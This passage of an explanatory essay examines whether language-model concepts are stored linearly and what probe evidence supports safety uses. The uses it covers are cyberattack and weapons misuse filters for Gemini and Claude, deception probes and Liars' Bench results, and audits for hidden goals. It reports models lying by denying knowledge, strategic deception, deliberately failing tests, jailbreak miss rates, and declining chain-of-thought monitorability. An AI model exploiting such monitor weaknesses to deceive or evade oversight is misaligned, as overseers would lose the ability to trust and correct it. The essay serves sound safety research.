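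Another way to judge autoencoders is by how useful their features are. If an autoencoder had isolated the features that a model uses, a classifier built on them should work better on new kinds of data than one built on raw activations. But according to Barin-Pacela and colleagues, Kantamneni and others found in 2025 that plain linear probes did better.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues blame the autoencoders' poor results on the learned dictionaries, not on superposition itself. In their simulations, the autoencoders learned directions that were substantially wrong, and a better way of choosing the active entries didn't help. On eight text-classification datasets with Gemma-2-2B, accuracy averaged 94.6% with autoencoder features, 95.6% with raw activations and 95.8% with sparse coding. Those tests used familiar kinds of text, and the difference between raw activations and sparse coding is too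 small to show much. The autoencoders' poor results are a reason to distrust current dictionaries, but they don't show that the underlying features are nonlinear.

### Is a circle still linear?

Many defenders of the hypothesis accept the circles but, like Olah, think that a linear feature can have two dimensions. Engels and colleagues agree, and propose this revision:

h ≈ V₁f₁ + V₂f₂ + V₃f₃ + …

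Each fᵢ is now a short list of numbers, such as a weekday's two coordinates, and the matrix Vᵢ maps it into a small subspace nearly perpendicular to the other subspaces. If every list has only one number, this is the original formula.

The revised claim, that concepts are stored in subspaces, allows for circles and spirals but is easier to satisfy. The whole activation space is also a subspace, so the claim means little unless the subspaces are small and irreducible. The test for irreducibility is purely statistical and measures only a degree of irreducibility. It is also unexplained why the search found so few interpretable examples.

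Yao and colleagues go further and argue that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. The weekday circle satisfies some of them and not others:

| Version | Claim | Weekday circle | Evidence against this version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Displacement | The same change of concept always adds the same vector | Fails for "the next day" | The offset varies between word pairs or contexts |
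| Decoding | A weighted sum recovers the property | Holds for the coordinates, fails for the day's number | A nonlinear decoder works on held-out data where linear probes fail |
| Superposition | The activation is a sum of feature directions, each scaled by its strength | Holds if one feature may have two directions | Changing a feature's size changes its meaning |
| Subspace | The concept occupies a small subspace | Holds | No small subspace is enough to change the concept alone |

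To test whether a concept is stored along a single direction or in a subspace, researchers could swap its value along the best single direction, then within the best plane, and try both swaps on values they didn't use to find the direction or the plane. If only the swap within the plane works, the concept needs more than one direction. They could then steer to points between the known values, as Gupta and colleagues did, to see whether the plane holds a continuous quantity or a few separate states.

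Distinguishing the superposition version from the decoding version would require a test on natural text, with certain combinations of concepts withheld from the probe's training data. If sparse coding recovered the concepts in the new combinations and linear probes didn't, the model would represent them linearly without making them linearly accessible. If both methods failed, the cause could be a poor sparse-coding dictionary or a nonlinear encoding.

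Storage by size in a large language model would be the most damaging result for all four versions. Doubling a vector would turn one item into another instead of strengthening it, and no small subspace would hold a single item. Csordás and colleagues suspect that large models might store items this way because they have to fit many features into limited space, but nobody has shown it yet. Lee and colleagues list circles and spirals in language models, but their only example of storage by size is the small recurrent network.

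## How much evidence each safety use requires

Developers can use a probe without knowing how the model stores the concept being detected. A filter for dangerous requests only has to sort requests correctly, so it makes little difference whether it detects a direction, a circle or a mere correlate of danger, provided its error rates hold up on real traffic. How the model stores the concept matters much more when someone claims that a model believes its answer is false, edits a feature in a deployed model, or argues that a model has no dangerous goals.

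| Use | Evidence it needs | Not enough on its own |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A monitor that flags text | Share of cases caught and share of false alarms at the chosen cut-off, on the kinds of input it will meet; a comparison with a monitor that only reads the text | A high AUROC on held-out examples from the training source |
| A claim about what a model believes or intends | Cases where something other than the probe establishes the belief; success when the wording is the same and the topic is new; edits showing that the model uses the representation | High accuracy on lies that researchers told the model to tell |
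| Steering or removing a feature in a deployed model | Effect on freely written answers, including the share of inputs where it backfires; side effects on ordinary use; a refitted probe after any removal | A good detection score |
| An argument that a dangerous property is absent | A high detection rate on known cases like the feared one; coverage of the situations where it would appear; a reason to think the method couldn't miss it | A probe that never fires |

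### Most alarms are false when the target is rare

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of dangerous requests (its *recall*), raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless ones, and 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million requests, 100 are dangerous and the monitor flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

Better recall hardly helps, because even if a monitor caught all 100, only 1% of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

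AUROC hides this problem because it does not depend on how rare the target is. If the scores of dangerous and harmless requests follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.96 means a recall of about 56% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, but only 11% at a rate of 0.01%.

Very low false-alarm rates are hard to verify. If a monitor raises no false alarms on n harmless examples, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% therefore takes about 30,000 harmless examples without a false alarm.

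The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If every alarm blocks the user, a 1% false alarm rate is far too high. An alarm could instead trigger only a second check with the same error rates. If the two checks make their mistakes independently, about 90 real cases and 100 false alarms remain from the million requests, so nearly half of the final alarms are real. If both checks wrongly flag the same harmless requests, the second removes far fewer false alarms.

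### The probes deployed with Gemini

Google DeepMind has built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on Gemini 2.5 Flash that informed the probes Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The probes read activations from the middle layer while the model processes the user's prompt.

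A probe scores each token, and something has to turn those scores into one score for the whole prompt. The plain linear probe averages them:

score = (1/n) Σⱼ w · hⱼ

A plain probe that averages over every token in the prompt fails on very long prompts. A 100-token harmful request in a 900,000-token prompt contributes only one nine-thousandth of the average. Kramár and colleagues tested such a probe on prompts of roughly that length, consisting mostly of harmless code, and it missed 99.13% of the attacks.

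Using the highest token score avoids the dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the cut-off, independently of the others, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance of being flagged. One probe built around the highest scores flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It passes each activation through a small network, takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens, and uses the window with the highest average. They compared it with the plain probe and with a separate Gemini model that they prompted to classify the same requests:

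| Kind of prompt | Plain linear probe | Selected probe | Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *False alarms* | | | |
| Ordinary short prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless short questions about security | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Ordinary long prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| *Missed attacks* | | | |
| Short prompts | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long prompts | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
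| Conversations of several turns | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) | 70.48% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks that another model disguised | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |

The selected probe performs almost as well as the prompted model overall and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, because Gemini has already computed the activations. Kramár and colleagues report a combined error of 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for the prompted model, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. But the probe misses between 2% and 42% of attacks depending on their kind, so its combined error is a poor guide to how well it detects any one kind. The training set of 3,175 examples included only 41 attacks spread over several turns, which may explain some of the misses on such conversations.

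Training on long prompts would also have solved the length problem. It cut a similar probe's miss rate on long prompts to 1.34%, at 22 times the training cost. That probe was tested on only 812 harmless long prompts. Another probe raised no alarms on them, but its true false-alarm rate could still be almost 0.4%.

If 1 in 10,000 short prompts were an attack, only about 1.3% of the selected probe's alarms on such prompts would be real. The probe therefore works better as the first stage of a *cascade*, in which it classifies prompts with very high or very low scores and passes the rest to the prompted model. Passing on 8% of the prompts gave a lower combined error than either the probe or the prompted model alone, but the error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain. The cost saving is much clearer, since one cascade did slightly better than Gemini 2.5 Flash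 at about a fiftieth of the cost.

None of this is evidence that Gemini represents cyberattacks as a direction. The selected probe is nonlinear, and the linear probe did much worse. Part of the gap comes from the averaging, and Kramár and colleagues also say they tuned their training set-up for larger probes.

### A linear probe as the first filter for Claude

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which Anthropic uses a linear probe to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5 against attempts to extract help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The probe reads activations from all layers at every token and smooths its score over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd token can't trigger it. When the score is high enough, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The system then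 uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to refuse.

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges on for further checking, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. An earlier version of the safeguards refused 0.38%. The new system also needed about 40 times less computation than a single large classifier that read every exchange. Testers made around 198,000 attempts to defeat it and found one serious weakness, but no method that got detailed answers to all eight of their target questions.

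Even a 0.05% refusal rate is high when dangerous exchanges are rare. It amounts to 500 refusals in a million exchanges, so if only 100 of those exchanges were dangerous, at most a fifth of the refusals could be justified. Anthropic may well find the unjustified refusals acceptable if they come with preventing help with weapons.

Cunningham and colleagues also found that the errors of the probe and the separate classifier were more independent than those of two separate classifiers. Independent errors let a second check catch what the first misses, which is a good reason to read activations even when a text classifier is available. An equal mix of the probe and the small classifier clearly beat either one alone on recorded attacks.

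It is hard to predict which new inputs will make a probe less accurate. In a five-week project in 2026, Wiryadi took probes that had been trained on synthetic English examples to detect high-stakes conversations, and tested them on Indonesian translations. The average AUROC on realistic benchmarks fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 in Llama 3.1 8B, with a similar drop in Gemma 3 12B. The earlier move from synthetic examples to realistic benchmarks had lowered it by 6% to 13%.

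### Detecting deception

Security experts can read a request and judge whether it asks for help with an attack. To label a model's statement as deceptive, they would also have to know what the model represents as true.

The best-known deception probes come from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, who trained them on Llama 3.3 70B. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) that the training examples came in pairs. One prompt told the model to pretend to be an honest person, the other told it to pretend to be a deceptive one, and both were followed by the same factual statement as the model's reply. The probe learned to distinguish the two cases using the model's activations on all but the last five tokens of the reply. It scored AUROCs above 0.96 on quite different situations, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately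 failing a test, but it also fired on some honest replies, including fiction.

That is impressive transfer from such simple data, but it has been hard to repeat elsewhere. Natarajan and colleagues used the same design on Gemma 2 9B and got an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten datasets. The score was 0.374 on one dataset that pressures the model to deny facts it knows. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) report 0.706 for their probe on role-play scenarios in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 0.964 for the original probe in the 70B model. Smaller models may represent deception less clearly.

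Natarajan and colleagues also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The choice of prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in their scores, and the choice of layer only 2.7%. They conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive, and that developers should build a separate probe for each kind of deception they want to detect. The first conclusion is doubtful, because a probe that detected something else the prompts bring about, such as playing a character, would depend on the prompts just as much. The second is more plausible, but its main support is an average AUROC of 0.797, reached by picking the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. The best single probe, chosen on separate examples, averaged 0.721.

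Newer tests use lies that models produced themselves. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, has 72,863 honest and dishonest responses from four open models. It counts a statement as a lie if the statement contradicts what the model consistently says when nothing pushes it to lie. In the hardest of its seven datasets, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though it has answered that question correctly elsewhere.

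*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that the benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B has an AUROC of 0.12 on these denials, which means it scores an honest answer as more deceptive than a lie about 88% of the time. A probe trained the same way on a middle layer ranks the answers well, but it catches none of the lies when its threshold is set to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions.

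Even a good ranking may reflect only the wording of the answers. In Llama's part of this dataset, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, and flagging every such denial gives an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest answers, all worded "I do not know the answer." They found a direction to separate the two using 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, each followed by the same scripted denials. The direction distinguished lies from identical honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but failed in the fourth. This is modest evidence that a model's knowledge can be detected while the model denies having it.

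Across the benchmark, none of the six detectors caught more than 47% of any model's lies when allowed false alarms on 1% of honest answers.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested different types of probe on four of the datasets with Mistral Small 24B. Probes trained on other data had average AUROCs of 0.41 to 0.48, while probes trained on part of each dataset averaged 0.93 on the rest. The low averages combine results well above and well below chance. A logistic probe scored up to 0.84 when the model had to pretend to be human or otherwise misdescribe itself, but only 0.13 or 0.14 on denials of knowledge. Lies are clearly decodable in this model, but the same probe doesn't decode all of them.

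Simpler methods still compete with probes. On Liars' Bench, the strongest detector overall was a language model that reads the transcript. It couldn't catch lies in which a model denied knowing something, because nothing in the transcript shows that the denial is false. A probe would be most valuable for detecting this kind of lie.

### Why known cases of deception are scarce

Liars' Bench labels false statements, but the greatest worry is strategic deception, in which a model deceives people to achieve something. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as this kind of deception.

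Some apparent deception may be a trained reflex. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice needn't be trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell such a reflex from deliberate deception, researchers would have to change what the listener knows or suspects and see whether the model changes its tactics.

In other cases the model may be playing a part. One benchmark prompt casts it as a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions that describe it snapping to attention. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would write prompts like the benchmark's, its answer was often an AI safety researcher. An actor who says false things on stage isn't deceiving the audience, so a deception probe arguably shouldn't flag a model that is playing a part.

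A prompt can also change what the model believes. After a prompt stating that it was Qwen, a different company's model, Gemini kept to that identity under most questioning. A prompt to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. If the first prompt really changed Gemini's belief, the model was being honest when it called itself Qwen, though a benchmark could easily label that a lie.

A model's written reasoning can sometimes show clearly that it is being deceptive, as when it writes out a plan to mislead someone. But a probe tested only on such cases may detect only deception that the model has put into words. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable source of labels. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence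 & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that some are weakening faster than they anticipated.

According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models improve. Probes may therefore be needed for monitoring that now relies on written reasoning, just as clear examples for testing them become harder to find.

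### When a direction counts as a belief

Philosophers have proposed standards for saying that a model represents or believes something. Harding (2023) sets out three conditions for representation, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) restates and partly disputes. The activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe addresses only the first condition. Editing the activations, as in the Othello network, addresses the other two, because the network then chooses moves for a board that differs from the real one.

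*Representation in large language models* rejects misrepresentation as a requirement for representation. It also objects to tying representation to one task, because the resulting claims are less general. But in a safety audit, a narrow claim is often an advantage. Researchers can test the claim that a model uses a particular direction to answer questions about geography, and that claim doesn't suggest that the same direction will work when the model talks about itself.

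Herrmann and Levinstein, who had earlier criticised truth probes for failing on negated sentences, propose four criteria for belief in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024):

| Criterion | What it asks of a truth direction | Why it isn't sufficient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | It gives true statements high scores where the model should know the answer | A correlated property, such as familiarity, can do the same |
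| Coherence | Its scores fit together, so that a statement and its negation add up to 1 | Many properties other than truth satisfy this |
| Uniformity | The same representation works in every domain | It could still be something the model never uses |
| Use | The model's behaviour depends on it | The dependence may hold only for one task |

"Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs" says that accuracy or coherence alone is not enough to show that a representation is a belief, and it treats uniformity across domains as a matter of degree. Current truth directions are only partly uniform, since they transfer between some domains, fail in others and can reverse when the model takes on a role. For some models and layers, it is fair to claim that a direction tracks what the model treats as true in simple factual statements, but calling that direction the model's belief goes beyond the evidence.

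Even a direction that met all four criteria would establish only what a model believes. Showing that the model wanted to mislead someone also requires evidence about its goals, because a model that says something it believes to be false may be following an instruction or telling a story. Smith and colleagues point out that this is harder for language models than for animals, whose basic drives are fairly well known.

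### Measured performance or a known mechanism?

One view is that a monitor, like a spam filter, needs only measured performance, not a theory of what it detects. If a probe reliably catches attacks on fresh data, it makes no practical difference which property it detects. Developers can sample recent traffic, have experts label it and adjust the probe's cut-off. When a new kind of input defeats the probe, as happened with long prompts, they can measure the error rate and reduce it.

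The opposing view starts from cases where nobody can take that measurement. Without confirmed examples of strategic deception, good results on instructed lies support a deception detector only if both kinds of deception have something in common inside the model. Smith and colleagues note that a detector can generalise only if some consistent mechanism operates whenever the model deceives. There may be no such mechanism. They give the example of a chess program that often plays a certain kind of attack because its search keeps finding it, although no part of the program represents that attack. A classifier trained on the program's internal states might then have no general feature to detect. Anyone who wants to pause a deployment solely because a probe fired would first have to show that the probe detects what it is meant to detect.

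A more pessimistic view is that current probes support neither kind of trust. Their error rates vary too much between inputs to count as measured performance, and no published experiment has identified a mechanism shared by all kinds of deception. Barez and colleagues are similarly cautious about interpretability as a whole, saying it isn't clear that current mechanistic approaches are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that existing methods handle badly.

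The pessimists seem right about deception but too harsh about misuse. Google and Anthropic tested their probes on the relevant kind of request, in systems that pass unclear or suspicious cases to a second classifier. Most cases are still decided by the probe alone, so attacks it scores as clearly harmless get through, but the test results for the combined systems include those misses. The results are good evidence for using a probe as a first filter that takes little compute, but not for trusting it against determined attackers. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attacks adapted to the defence. For deception, neither the measurements nor the mechanism are available yet. A probe can still help decide which transcripts a person should read first, because a wrong score wastes only the reader's time.

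A probe's measured performance may also no longer hold after the model is updated, because the probe's weights were fitted to the activations of one model. The developer therefore has to test the probe again after every update. Optimising a model against a probe can invalidate the probe altogether.

### Steering or removing a feature in a deployed model

A direction that detects a behaviour well may be poor at changing it. Bajwa and Poesio compared differences of means with the weights of logistic probes for three behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For deception and for recognising high stakes, the logistic weights were better at detecting and the differences of means were better at steering. For *sycophancy*, agreeing with a user who is wrong, it was the other way round. The best layer for steering was sometimes well before the best layer for detecting. Steering also sometimes changed only how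 the model judged a text or only what it wrote, so the measure of success has to match the intended use.

A steering edit that is always on also needs a stricter test than a monitor does. A monitor's mistake on a harmless request may only lead to a second check, but a steering mistake changes the answer itself. Suppose the unwanted behaviour appears in 1 reply in 10,000, and steering eliminates it but spoils 1% of the other replies. It then spoils about 100 replies for every bad one it prevents. Developers could avoid most of these side effects by switching the edit on only when a monitor fires, but the edit would then do nothing in the cases the monitor missed.

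The evidence required also depends on what the developer claims. A developer who says steering halved flattery in a set of tests needs only a fair sample of conversations and the share of replies in which steering backfired. Claiming to have removed an ability from the model requires far more evidence, because a refitted probe may still find the targeted property and other parts of the model may compensate for the loss.

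### Arguing that a dangerous property is absent

A negative result from a probe is weak evidence of safety unless the probe has high recall. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of having a hidden goal before testing, and the probe gives a false positive on 1% of models without one. A negative result lowers that chance to about 5% if the probe detects half of all hidden goals, and to about 0.6% if it detects 95% of them. For strategic deception, nobody knows which of these recall rates is closer to the truth, because recall has to be measured on confirmed cases.

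An argument that a model lacks a property, if based on linear probes, has to assume that this particular property would be linearly readable wherever it occurred. A monitor doesn't need that assumption for every concept, and can succeed even if only some are linear. Running the probe on thousands more prompts doesn't necessarily strengthen the argument for absence. If a probe ranks denials of knowledge below honest answers, it will keep missing denials for the same reason. The property may also be inactive in all the test situations, or the model may represent it at another layer or in a form that linear probes can't read.

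Researchers can measure recall by planting the property themselves. One team fine-tunes some copies of a model to hide something, and a second team applies the detection method to all the copies without knowing which ones hide something. This is probably the best evidence available, but planted cases may differ from natural ones. Al Zami and colleagues cite Cooney's finding that existing models fine-tuned to lie often don't believe what they deny. Smith and colleagues add that checking whether fine-tuning has implanted a belief is about as hard as finding out what an ordinary model believes.

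A narrower claim is easier to defend. A developer could report that a method found 45 of 50 planted goals and found none in the real model across a stated set of situations. Neither this result nor the tests on known lies can show whether a goal that arose by itself would look like a planted one.
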